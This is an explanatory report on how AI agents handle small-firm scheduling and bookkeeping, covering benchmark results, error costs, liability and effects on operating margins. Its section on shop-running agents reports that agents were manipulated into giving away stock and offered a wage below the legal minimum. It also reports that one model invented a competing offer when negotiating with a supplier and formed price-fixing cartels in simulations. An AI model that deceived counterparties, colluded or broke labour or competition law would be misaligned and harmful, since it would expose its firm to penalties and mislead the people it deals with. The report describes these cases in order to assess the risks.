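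Software that predicts late payment, such as Intuit's Payments Agent, could help estimate that 20 percent. The owner can then arrange an overdraft in advance or delay an order for parts. Overdraft interest doesn't affect the operating margin, so better cash planning can keep a firm in business without changing that margin.

### Language models, forecasting models and solvers

Solvers and forecasting models existed decades before AI agents, but few small firms had the skills to use them. A language model can read messages from staff and customers, turn their requests into constraints for a solver, and explain the resulting plan in plain language.

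The translation takes judgement. Suppose Ana texts that she would rather not work both Saturday and Sunday. If the language model records this as a fixed rule, the cheapest rota costs $840. If it records a preference worth $50, the solver keeps the $760 rota, because honouring the preference would cost $80 more. The right reading depends on how the owner wants to treat Ana, so the software should prompt the owner to choose.

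Sze and Zhang (2026), in *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler*, describe a similar division of labour in a system they built at Microsoft. In their example, one martial arts team in a shared gym needs two two-hour training sessions at least two days apart. The language model interprets preferences such as keeping Friday fairly light, looks up free slots and proposes times. Ordinary code checks the session lengths, rest days and clashes, and a person reviews the result.

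Language models are much less dependable when they have to produce the whole schedule themselves. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems in plain English, without a solver or any other tool. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a valid schedule for 55.9 percent of the problems, and the average across the models was 15.2 percent.

Many of these problems are far harder than scheduling a small firm's staff, but the nurse-rostering problems are more similar to it. In one set, the models averaged 97.0 percent on easy problems, 62.4 percent on medium and 1.7 percent on hard. In another set, with about 30 constraints per problem, GPT-5.5 produced valid rotas for at least 85 percent of problems at every level of difficulty, while six of the models produced no valid rotas.

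GPT-5.5's success rate on 470 matched problems also fell, from 84.0 to 61.5 percent, when Sharma and Sharma changed the order of the constraints, the setting and the phrasing but not the underlying problem. For five weaker models, reordering the constraints alone changed the number of broken rules by more than chance would explain. A manager who lists the same requests in a different order could therefore get a worse rota. The success rates are probably out of date, because stronger models have come out since and the tests used default settings without extended reasoning. Checking a rota with ordinary code is still worthwhile because it costs almost nothing.

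In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), the same researchers instead had small language models translate each problem into a compact formal description, which a solver then worked on. On 300 problems, every small model they tested produced more valid schedules this way, and some came close to much larger models.

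However, a solver can't account for a constraint that nobody gave it. If the owner promised Ana last spring that she would never work Sundays, and nobody wrote it down, the $760 rota is unusable if it schedules her for one. Small firms rely on many such understandings about who can't work together, who needs to leave at three and who owes whom a swap.

Forecasting models work poorly with sparse data. If emergency calls arrive independently at an average of four per Saturday, the number will fall between one and eight on about 96 percent of Saturdays, however good the forecast. A small firm would also need about 25 Saturdays of records to estimate that average to within 20 percent, and by then the season will have changed. A chain with a hundred branches collects a hundred such records every Saturday.

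### A scheduling agent for small employers

Rippling, an American payroll and personnel software company, introduced a Workforce Scheduling Agent in November. The company's description, reproduced in Releasebot's *Rippling Release Notes* (2026), begins with the owner of a small coffee shop who schedules Maya for fifty hours and Sam for twenty. The owner notices some of Maya's hours will count as overtime and takes her off Friday, but Sam already works that day, so somebody else has to cover the shift.

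The agent drafts the following week's rota and emails the manager when it is ready. It keeps checking the rota and suggests changes when the data change. When somebody calls in sick, it suggests eligible replacements for the manager to approve. Firms can switch on automatic replacement, which offers the shift to eligible colleagues in ranked order until one accepts. If an employee drops a shift with a note about a doctor's appointment, colleagues who are offered the shift don't see the note.

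Rippling uses a language model to set how many people work each day and who fills each shift. The model looks up leave, pay rates and the jobs each person can do, following written instructions on what to gather and how much weight to give each fact. If the shop connects a till system such as Square, a separate forecasting model uses its past orders. Ordinary code handles permissions and anything that must give the same result every time, and it keeps the draft separate from the live rota until the manager approves it.

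Two runs for the same week can produce different rotas. Rippling considers this acceptable because a manager reviews each one. A coffee shop's week is much simpler to schedule than the hard problems in SCHEDBench, but managers who approve drafts at a glance would lose most of the protection that review provides.

Rippling also admits that most of the information needed to make a good rota is in the manager's head. Businesses also differ on what makes a rota good. Some restaurants told the company that they are overstaffed if labour costs more than 30 percent of sales. A clothing retailer staffs by foot traffic, because a shopper who buys nothing needs about as much help as one who spends $400. The weather forecast matters more to a beachside restaurant in San Francisco, because fog empties the patio.

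Workforce.com sells a similar product, *AI Scheduling Agent*, which lets a manager type instructions such as "Don't schedule Jordan on Tuesday mornings". It applies overtime, rest and child-labour rules as it builds the rota, compares the result with the labour budget and publishes nothing until the manager approves. Both products depend on records in their makers' own systems, so a firm that keeps its leave calendar on paper has to enter it first.

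### Measured returns

The best evidence on scheduling comes from a randomised experiment that did not involve AI. *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?* (2026), a review by Soon, a company that sells scheduling software, describes the experiment, which ran in 28 Gap clothing stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas between November 2015 and August 2016. Nineteen stores introduced fixed shift times, gave employees the same shifts from week to week and guaranteed some part-timers at least 20 hours. These stores also introduced an app for swapping shifts and matched staffing more carefully to busy times. The other nine stores were the comparison group.

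Sales rose by 3.3 percent and labour fell by 1.8 percent relative to the comparison stores, so productivity (sales per labour hour) rose by 5.1 percent. These figures include every store in its assigned group, however well its managers followed the plan. A widely quoted 7 percent rise in sales comes from a separate report and is a median for the treated stores, so it can't replace the 3.3 percent average.

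The experiment had some flaws. Three of the 19 treated stores had taken part in a pilot and were not assigned to that group at random. Thirteen received extra staff hours from a central fund, which may explain part of the increase in sales. All 28 stores had already ended on-call shifts and begun to announce rotas two weeks ahead, so the experiment measured only the benefit of further changes. A firm that still changes its rota at short notice might gain more or less.

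The Gap stores did better with more stable shifts, which is a problem for software that redraws the rota every week to follow demand. Requiring the same shifts each week adds a constraint to the scheduling problem, which can never lower the calculated cost and will often raise it. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the stores' labour savings to greater effort and less lateness. Software that counts only wages would miss both effects and could choose a rota that looks cheaper but leaves the shop worse off. A small firm could set its scheduling software to penalise changes to people's shifts, although nobody knows how large the penalty should be.

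Soon also cites an estimate of $2.9 million in added revenue over 35 weeks, against out-of-pocket costs of about $31,200. The revenue figure doesn't subtract the cost of the clothes, so it greatly overstates the gain in profit. The stores also belonged to a large chain with plenty of customers to serve, and a plumbing company whose plumbers are already busy might not sell 3.3 percent more.

For planning more broadly, the best evidence comes from online shops. *The Value of Descriptive Analytics* (Berman and Israeli, 2022) studied more than 1,500 retail websites that began using an analytics dashboard at different times. The dashboard summarised the retailers' data but did not use AI to make decisions. The study used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares adopters with other retailers, weighted so that their revenue followed the same trend before adoption. Average weekly revenue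 rose by 4 to 10 percent after adoption.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *The Added Value of Data Analytics*, covered more than 1,000 websites and estimated the increase at 8 to 29 percent of monthly revenue. It found more transactions and customers, but no change in average basket size. Both versions found gains only among retailers that used the dashboard. This is consistent with the information having helped, but retailers that logged in regularly may also have become more attentive to the business in other ways. The revenue figures do not show whether the extra sales covered any extra spending on advertising or discounts.

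No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given AI forecasting or scheduling tools to some small firms and compared their results with those of firms that did not receive them. The available figures come from sellers. Workforce.com's page for its *AI Scheduling Agent* advertises an 11 percent decrease in labour costs, about six times the reduction in the Gap experiment, but does not explain how the company measured it.

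## How reliably do AI agents do this work?

Bookkeeping is easier to test than scheduling, because an accountant can work out the correct entries beforehand and compare an agent's answers with them. The best models now beat junior accountants on some well-defined tasks, but they seldom complete a long, complicated one without a mistake. Most of the organisations that run these tests sell accounting software or AI training data, so it matters how they chose the tasks and scored the answers.

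### Tests of bookkeeping since 2025

In 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, had models keep a real software company's books for a year. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of those calculated by a certified public accountant (CPA), according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later in the year they were off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before working through the source data. They then struggled to correct these mistakes and made more as a result. Those models are long out of date, but few later tests have covered one set of books for so long.

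Sorting bank transactions into accounts is a simpler job. In 2025 Digits, which sells accounting software with built-in AI, tested 19 general-purpose models on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses, and none got more than 70 percent right. Its latest test, *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, used 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and an independent panel of accountants decided the correct answers. The best general model scored 81 percent, or 87 percent with extra tools and instructions. Five models beat the outsourced accountants who did the same work, although the announcement doesn't give the accountants' score. Digits' own product scored 97.8 percent, but Digits designed the test, and four businesses are a small sample.

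Models from late 2025 did much worse on messier work. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 172 workflows taken from real emails and spreadsheets at financial institutions and at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Most workflows combined several tasks, such as finding figures in different files, calculating with them and writing a report. Human graders passed 38.4 percent of the workflows completed by GPT 5.1 Pro. A small firm's spreadsheets are far smaller than Enron's, but they may be just as messy.

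DualEntry, which sells AI-based ERP software, has published several rounds of results on 101 tasks. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) lists eight categories of 12 or 13 tasks each, including bank reconciliation, supplier bills and the month-end close. One category is multiple-choice questions about accounting concepts. In an example from Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the model has to name the right account for a $450 payment to Staples. Ordinary code marks each answer right or wrong.

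The top score was 77.3 percent in the spring and 79.2 percent in May. Abaza (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* that it had reached 84.2 percent by August. The whole increase amounts to about seven tasks. Also, 42 models were tested in August, compared with 19 in the spring, which by itself makes a higher top score more likely.

The set-up also seems to matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6 percent on an earlier version of the leaderboard and 80.2 percent in August, when it beat the newer Opus 5 by eight points. The model was the same both times, so the difference probably comes from the tools, settings or grading.

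Accuracy also varies widely between tasks, which overall scores don't show. Chun, DualEntry's chief financial officer, wrote in May that models which understood accounting concepts often did badly on bank reconciliation and the month-end close, but gave no figures for either. A DualEntry engineer told Accounting Today that a model could score 92 percent on classifying transactions and only 30 to 40 percent on journal entries, which record a transaction's effect on several accounts and must balance exactly. He also said models good at arithmetic often scored above 90 percent on bank reconciliation, while those that skipped a step failed badly. An owner who wants help with the month-end close therefore learns little from a high score on classification.

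The test closest to a very small firm's needs covers a British company's quarterly value-added tax (VAT) return. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) had an openly available Chinese model enter 59 transactions from his own company's books. The model took 68 minutes and cost $2.73 to run, and the net tax came within 7 pence of the figure people had calculated. He estimates that an outside accountant typically charges £750 to £2,100 a quarter. However, people had already found the invoices and written notes on anything the documents did not explain, which can be the slowest part of the job. The test also covers only one quarter at one firm, and a net total can be right even when individual entries are wrong.

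### The hardest bookkeeping test, and a comparison with accountants

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a tougher test from Mercor, which sells expert-written data for training AI, and Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending. It has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. The agent receives a short request and must find the relevant files itself, seven or eight on average. Accountants wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, such as stating a correct balance, and a separate language model marks the answers. Its marks matched those of human experts on 97.1 percent of a sample of criteria.

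In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 58 percent of the tasks every model failed every attempt. The best models usually found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. In one case, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted to a particular use.

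High accuracy can also be expensive. With a limit of $50 per task, Fable 5 cost $32.36 on average, while Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, scored within four points of it for $5.25. Lowering the limit to $1 cut Fable 5's score from 55.2 to 11.8 percent. For $32.36, a firm that pays its office manager $30 an hour could get more than an hour of the manager's time.

Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose tasks from companies on which three earlier models had scored badly, so the results understate how well agents do on ordinary bookkeeping. The agents also couldn't ask questions, whereas an office manager unsure about the $15,000 would probably have phoned somebody.

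The newest models do better. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4. The three are effectively tied because the margins of error are nearly five points. The rise in scores since July may be partly because the test now has 100 tasks instead of 160. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books", because the best ones fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first attempt.

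People also find such tasks hard. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) gave simplified versions of four of them to 12 licensed CPAs with an average of five and a half years' experience. The accountants scored about 37 percent on average, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent in all 20 attempts and took no more than ten minutes on any of them. Each criterion it met cost $0.21, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

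The comparison is a fair test of speed and attention to detail, but not of an accountant's whole job. The accountants had never seen the companies before and had no colleagues to ask, whereas a bookkeeper who has worked for the plumbing company for six years would know which supplier always sends its invoices twice. A single overlooked number could also ruin a score because later answers depended on it. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30 percent. Still, an agent that makes mistakes may be no worse than the person it replaces, so a small firm should compare the agent's error rate with its current one.

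### Agents that run a shop

Running a business takes hundreds of connected decisions, many involving people who want something. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, tested how Claude handles such decisions by letting it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude was responsible for stock, prices and staying solvent, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes far below cost.

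Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check the supplier's price and delivery time before quoting to a customer. Anthropic credits these procedures with much of the improvement. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, presumably because it ran on the same model as the first agent and shared its weaknesses.

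Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the current version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores agents on the money they have left at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a competitive version this August, three models ran rival machines and Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate, because rivals compete for the same customers.

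Andon Labs now has a real shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first needed a reminder of a policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a report by the news site SFGate that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so this is weak evidence about the quality of Luna's decisions. Luna's need for a reminder is more relevant to back-office work, where an agent has to keep applying rules set months earlier.

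### Why 99 percent accuracy is not enough

Even when accuracy per entry is high, a month's accounts can be likely to contain an error. If each entry has a probability *p* of being correct and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* entries are correct is *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy, that is about 37 percent for 100 entries and 22 percent for a company with 150 transactions a month. At the 97.8 percent that Digits reports for its own product, it is about 11 percent for 100 entries. A 95 percent chance of getting all 100 right would require about 99.95 percent accuracy per entry.

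In practice, errors often cluster rather than occur independently. An agent that misunderstands one wholesaler's invoices may put all twelve in the wrong account and get everything else right. At the same average accuracy, clustered errors produce more months without mistakes and a few very bad ones. Clusters are also easier to fix, since one new rule may correct all twelve invoices.

Some mistakes also carry forward. If an agent leaves out a $500 supplier bill in January, the company's records will show $500 too little owed at the end of every month until somebody notices. An agent that later tries to explain the gap may add a second wrong entry to cover the first. This is one way books that are within 1 percent of the truth after a month can be much further off by the end of the year.

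Reconciliation stops part of this drift, but only where the outside record differs from the firm's own.

| Mistake | Does bank reconciliation reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of $3,348 recorded as $3,438 | Yes, the amounts differ | The invoice |
| The same payment recorded twice | Yes, the bank shows only one | A rule against repeated entries |
| An office repair booked as job materials | No, the total is right | Somebody who knows about the repair |
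| A finished job that nobody invoiced | No, there is no payment to match | A comparison of job sheets and invoices |
| The wrong tax code on a purchase | No, the total is right | A tax rule or an accountant |
| A payment to a thief's bank account | No, the books and the bank agree | A call to the supplier before payment |

Benchek and colleagues give an example from an invented law firm. The agent, running on Muse Spark 1.1, had to check the account that records costs the firm pays on its clients' behalf. The ledger and the account both showed a zero balance, so the agent concluded that the accounts needed no correction. But both left out $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers, which the firm had wrongly recorded as ordinary expenses. The agent had seen the bills but never opened the document that determined how to treat them.

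### What a document costs after checking

Whether an imperfect agent is worth using depends on how long it takes to check its work and what the remaining mistakes cost. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose the plumbing company's office manager takes 6 minutes to process a document by hand. With an agent, the manager spends 1.5 minutes reviewing each document, and 5 percent of documents need a 10-minute repair, which adds an average of half a minute. The agent saves an average of 4 minutes per document, worth $2 at $30 an hour.

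Some errors get past the review. If 0.5 percent of documents contain an undetected error that eventually costs $100, such as a tax penalty or an overpayment, the average loss is $0.50 per document and the net saving falls to $1.50. On 300 documents a month, that comes to $450 before the cost of the software. This figure is only the value of the time saved and the errors avoided, and whether any of it becomes profit depends on how the firm uses the 20 hours saved.

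In this example the agent gets 94.5 percent of documents right, and the manager catches ten out of every eleven errors. If the manager is equally careful at other levels of accuracy, the saving changes as follows:

| Documents correct before review | Need repair | Undetected errors | Net saving per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% | $1.95 |
| 94.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% | $1.50 |
| 87.0% | 11.8% | 1.2% | $0.48 |
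| 81.0% | 17.3% | 1.7% | −$0.34 |

Three of these accuracy levels are scores from Digits' latest test. That test involves sorting bank transactions, which is a different job from processing a whole document, and a wrong category often costs far less than $100. The firm breaks even at about 83.5 percent accuracy. Most of the loss at lower accuracy comes from undetected errors rather than repair time, so a firm may gain more from better checks than from a slightly better model.

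Skipping the review can lose money even when an agent seems reliable. In the original example, it would raise the time saved per document from 4 minutes to 6 minutes, worth $3.00, but 5.5 percent of documents would then contain an undetected error. At $100 each, these errors would cost an average of $5.50 per document, turning the saving into a loss of $2.50. Skipping the review pays only if the average undetected error costs less than $20, which may be true of small receipts but probably not of supplier invoices or payroll.

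A second AI could do some of the checking, although this can create extra work. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested models on financial statements from 43 large American companies, with and without inserted errors. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95 to 100 percent of the correct statements as faulty. One run produced no false alarms and found every error when the figures were exact, but only 79 percent of errors when they were rounded, as in most published accounts. The models worked from a fixed checklist, and a better-designed prompt might help.

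### Who answers for mistakes, fraud and wrongful payments?

The firm that uses an AI agent is usually the first to be held liable for its mistakes, because the agent itself can't be. Tax authorities generally hold a business responsible for its own return, whoever or whatever prepared it. If an agent records a private purchase as a company expense, the company will probably owe the missing tax with interest, and perhaps a penalty. The owner may have a claim against an accountant who carelessly signed off the return. Any claim against the software maker depends on local law and the contract, which often limits what a customer can recover. The rules vary by country, but an owner who lets an agent prepare the return should still read it before filing.

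If an agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, the firm can ask for the money back, but money paid to a thief is often gone within hours. The bank may treat the payment as authorised because the instruction came through the firm's own account, and rules that protect consumers from this kind of fraud often give businesses less protection or none. The firm may still owe the real supplier. Some insurance policies cover payment fraud, but an owner would need to check whether they include payments started by software.

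The shop experiments suggest that agents can be easy to deceive. An Anthropic employee convinced the shop's agent, without evidence, that a department had voted for a name for its new chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an agent running a vending machine to give away its entire stock. A thief could try a similar deception on a plumbing company by emailing to say that its wholesaler has changed banks. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the agent no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. A small firm can also prevent the agent from changing suppliers' bank details.

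Agents can also break the law without anybody deceiving them. The shop's agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later until an employee warned them that a 1958 American law forbids this. The shopkeeping agent offered somebody a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 invented a cheaper rival offer while negotiating with a supplier, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. These were only simulations, but an owner whose agent fixed prices with a real competitor could face an investigation. The risk is small if an agent only reads invoices, and grows if the agent can negotiate, hire or set prices.

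### Companies that sold automated bookkeeping

Two well-known companies that promised to do the bookkeeping for small American firms failed. Each had raised about $100 million, according to Public Accountant. ScaleFactor closed first, and Forbes alleged that it had used low-paid bookkeepers in the Philippines while presenting their work as AI. Bench combined human bookkeepers with software and planned to have its engineers automate client requests one by one until the system could reconcile accounts by itself. It had gained nearly 40,000 customers when it suddenly shut its platform in December 2024, after 13 years.

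Public Accountant attributes Bench's failure to the difficulty of automating accounting. That is plausible, since every client has its own exceptions that need an engineer or a bookkeeper. But start-ups also fail because they spend too much or charge too little, and neither company had the models that topped this year's tests. For customers, the more lasting lesson is the risk of depending on a single supplier. A firm whose bookkeeping service closes in December may have to find its records, choose new software and finish its accounts just as the tax year ends. It can reduce that risk by keeping the ledger in its own name and saving a copy every month.

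## How would saved hours become a higher margin?

An hour saved in the office doesn't change a firm's accounts by itself. The operating margin rises only if the firm pays somebody less as a result, or uses the hour to earn more from customers. A short formula gives the direct effect of lower costs:

change in operating margin = *b* × *a* × *s* × *c* − *f*

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative firm |
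|---|---|---|
| *b* | Back-office cost as a share of revenue | 8% |
| *a* | Share of that work the tool handles | 50% |
| *s* | Net saving on the work it handles, after checking and corrections | 40% |
| *c* | Cashable share, the part of the saving that lowers what the firm pays out | 50% |
| *f* | Full cost of the tool as a share of revenue | 0.3% |

Suppose a firm has revenue of $1 million and an operating profit of $100,000. Its back office costs $80,000 a year. The tool is used on $40,000 worth of that work and saves 40 percent of it, or $16,000. Half of that saving, $8,000, comes off the firm's bills, and the tool costs $3,000. Profit therefore rises by $5,000, and the margin goes from 10.0 to 10.5 percent.

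If none of the saving is cashable, the firm pays the same wages as before plus $3,000 for the tool, and the margin falls to 9.7 percent. The firm breaks even when *c* equals *f* / (*b* × *a* × *s*), which here is just under 19 percent.

The formula covers only costs that appear in the accounts, so *b* leaves out an owner's unpaid evening work. The tool's cost includes everything the firm pays to make it work. A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, or 0.024 percent of this firm's revenue. Most of the $3,000 would probably go on set-up, training and extra accounting software.

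A back-office cost of 8 percent of revenue is high for a plumbing company. The earlier estimate for Canadian contractors was a little under 4 percent. At 4 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, the margin rises by only 0.1 points, or $1,000 a year. Even if back-office work became free, a firm that spends 4 percent of its revenue on it would directly gain at most 4 points of margin.

### Which input matters most?

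The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Low value | Change in margin | High value | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-office cost (*b*) | 4% | +0.10 points | 12% | +0.90 points |
| Share handled (*a*) | 20% | +0.02 | 80% | +0.98 |
| Net saving (*s*) | 10% | −0.10 | 70% | +1.10 |
| Cashable share (*c*) | 0% | −0.30 | 100% | +1.30 |
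| Cost of the tool (*f*) | 0.05% | +0.75 | 1% | −0.20 |

Doubling any one of the first four inputs raises the gain from 0.5 to 1.3 points. The cashable share matters most because it could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It is also the hardest to know in advance. An owner can find the back-office cost in the accounts and test the tool on a month of documents, but the cashable share depends on later decisions about staff and suppliers.

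Because the formula multiplies these inputs, a more capable model can't raise the margin if the cashable share is zero. It would handle more documents and save more time, but the margin would still fall by the cost of the tool.

The formula also overstates the saving from a tool that makes mistakes, because it treats errors as lost time. A tax penalty costs cash even when the time saved doesn't save any. In the earlier document example, if half of the time saved is cashable, the cash saving after undetected errors is about 17 percent of what the work had cost by hand, compared with 25 percent under the formula.

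Economists use a similar multiplication for whole economies. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the fraction of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size. He estimated a gain of under 1 percent over ten years, but relied on studies of AI models that are now out of date.

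In the illustrative firm, the equivalent figure is *b* × *a* × *s*, or 1.6 percent of revenue. A national estimate needs little further adjustment, because somebody can use the freed hours elsewhere and much of the software fee is another company's income. For the owner, the cashable share and the fee reduce the gain to 0.5 percent of revenue.

### Which savings are cashable?

Paid overtime, agency staff and outside bookkeeping are easier to cut than a salary because the firm buys them in small amounts. In the document example, an agent saved the office manager 20 hours a month, worth $600 at $30 an hour. If the manager has a fixed salary and works ordinary hours, the firm saves no money. If the manager used to work eight hours of overtime a month at $45 an hour and no longer needs to, the firm saves $360 a month.

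Jobs also come in whole units. Twenty hours is about an eighth of a full-time month, and a ten-person company can't cut its office manager's pay by an eighth unless the manager agrees to shorter hours. A company with eight office clerks that saved the same percentage of hours could leave one post empty the next time a clerk resigned. Smaller firms can therefore probably turn a smaller share of their saved hours into cash, even when the software works equally well.

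Surveys suggest that staff spend much of the saved time on more work. In May, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026), which belongs to an American business lobby, surveyed 1,070 employees of firms with 2 to 499 staff. *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire* (Fwu and Cosar, 2026) reports a companion survey of 750 owners and operators. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

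| Use of the time saved | Employees | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| More or better work | 59% | 65% |
| Learning, planning or reviewing work | 43% | 56% |
| Stretch assignments or new responsibilities | 27% | 38% |
| Less overtime or fewer extra hours | 28% | 36% |
| Breaks and personal tasks | 23% | 30% |

Of these uses, only less overtime directly lowers the firm's costs, and only if the firm pays for overtime. More or better work may bring in revenue later, but customers won't pay extra for a tidier supplier list. The percentages are shares of people, not hours, so the 28 percent can't be used as a value for *c*.

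The owners' figures are probably too favourable, because the survey asked this question only of owners who said AI had a mostly positive effect on their employees' speed or quality. Most of the AI use was also quite different from back-office automation. Among employees who used AI, 64 percent mainly used it for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, while 6 percent used it to automate workflows with little human involvement.

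The clearest example of a saving that lowers a firm's spending comes from freelance work. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used spending records from Ramp, his employer, to follow firms that had hired freelancers through sites such as Upwork before ChatGPT came out. Among the firms that had relied on these sites most, spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about 3 cents for every dollar that freelance spending fell. In the next most reliant group, it rose by 30 cents.

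Those ratios probably overstate the saving. They leave out AI bought from Google and Microsoft, and the cost of staff who set up and maintain the tools. The heaviest users' freelance spending was also unusually high in late 2021, so part of the drop might have happened anyway. And freelance sites sell a lot of writing, coding and design, which most firms can stop buying from one month to the next more easily than they can stop paying an office manager.

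### Using the time to earn more

Saved hours that don't reduce costs can still raise profit if the firm uses them to earn more revenue. Suppose the tool frees 150 of the owner's hours a year and saves nothing else. The owner could spend them on repairs billed at $100 an hour, with $3,000 in expenses for parts and travel. Or the owner could use them to win $200,000 of installation work that costs $188,000 in employee pay, subcontractors and materials.

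| | Before | Owner does repairs | Owner wins installation jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,015,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Extra cost of the jobs | – | $3,000 | $188,000 |
| Cost of the tool | – | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Operating profit | $100,000 | $109,000 | $109,000 |
| Operating margin | 10.0% | 10.7% | 9.1% |

The repairs and the installations each add $9,000 to profit, but the repairs raise the margin and the installations lower it. Extra revenue raises the margin only if the firm keeps a larger share of it as profit, after paying for the tool, than it kept of its revenue before. That share is 60 percent for the repairs and 4.5 percent for the installations.

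A lower margin isn't necessarily bad for the owner, who lives on the profit, but it leaves less room for mistakes. A 5 percent overrun on the installation jobs would erase the gain. Both plans also need customers, so a plumber with a three-week waiting list can sell the extra hours at once but one with few bookings can't.

A growing firm can also turn saved hours into profit without cutting jobs. Suppose revenue rises from $1 million to $1.3 million, and 20 cents of each extra dollar remains after paying for parts, plumbers and vans. That adds $60,000 to profit before any extra office costs. If the firm hires a half-time clerk for $30,000 to handle the extra paperwork, profit is $130,000 and the margin stays at 10.0 percent. If a $4,000 tool does the clerk's work instead, profit is $156,000 and the margin is 12.0 percent.

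In the second case, office payroll stays the same, so the saving is visible only by comparison with what payroll would have been if the firm had hired a clerk. The saving may also be temporary, because the firm might still need the clerk when revenue reaches $1.6 million.

### Faster payment, fewer penalties and lower fees

When customers pay sooner, a firm needs less working capital, the money it ties up in day-to-day trading. The amount customers owe at any time is roughly annual credit sales × days to pay / 365. If all of the $1 million firm's sales are on credit, customers owe it $123,288 when they take 45 days to pay and $109,589 when they take 40. Getting paid five days sooner, as Intuit advertises for its Payments Agent, frees about $13,700.

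The $13,700 isn't profit, because the firm had already counted the sales as revenue. The firm receives this cash only once, but if it uses it to reduce an overdraft at 9 percent interest, it saves $1,233 a year. That raises the pre-tax margin by 0.12 points and leaves the operating margin unchanged.

The operating margin can rise if the firm uses the cash to buy more cheaply. If a wholesaler gives 2 percent off for payment a month early, the firm could save $274 a month on $13,700 of parts, or $3,288 a year, which is 0.33 points of margin. Better reminders may also reduce the number of customers who never pay, and their unpaid bills count as an operating cost. But the firm's suppliers can use the same software, and then the firm has to pay sooner too.

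Penalties are a simpler case because the firm keeps all the money it saves. Avoiding a $500 fine for a late tax return adds 0.05 percentage points to the margin. But if the tool files on time and gets the return wrong, the firm could lose that $500 again.

The firm may save more on outside bookkeeping. If the $1 million firm, like the Canadian contractors, spends 1.2 percent of its revenue on accountants and other professionals, it pays them $12,000 a year. Whether AI lowers that bill depends partly on bargaining. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, negotiated a lower fee with its own auditor by arguing that AI would make the audit cheaper. The Hans India's *KPMG Pushes Auditor for Lower Fees* puts the cut at 14 percent.

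The same percentage would save the small firm $1,680, or 0.17 percentage points of margin. But KPMG knows exactly what an audit involves, and it is a prestigious client that an auditor would not want to lose. A plumbing company has neither advantage, so its strongest argument for a lower fee is a cheaper quote from another bookkeeper.

### Will small firms do more themselves, or buy more in?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using a market brings transaction costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each deal. A firm avoids some of these costs by employing people and directing their work, but this becomes harder as the firm takes on more people and more kinds of work. The firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out in the market or leaving it to another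 firm.

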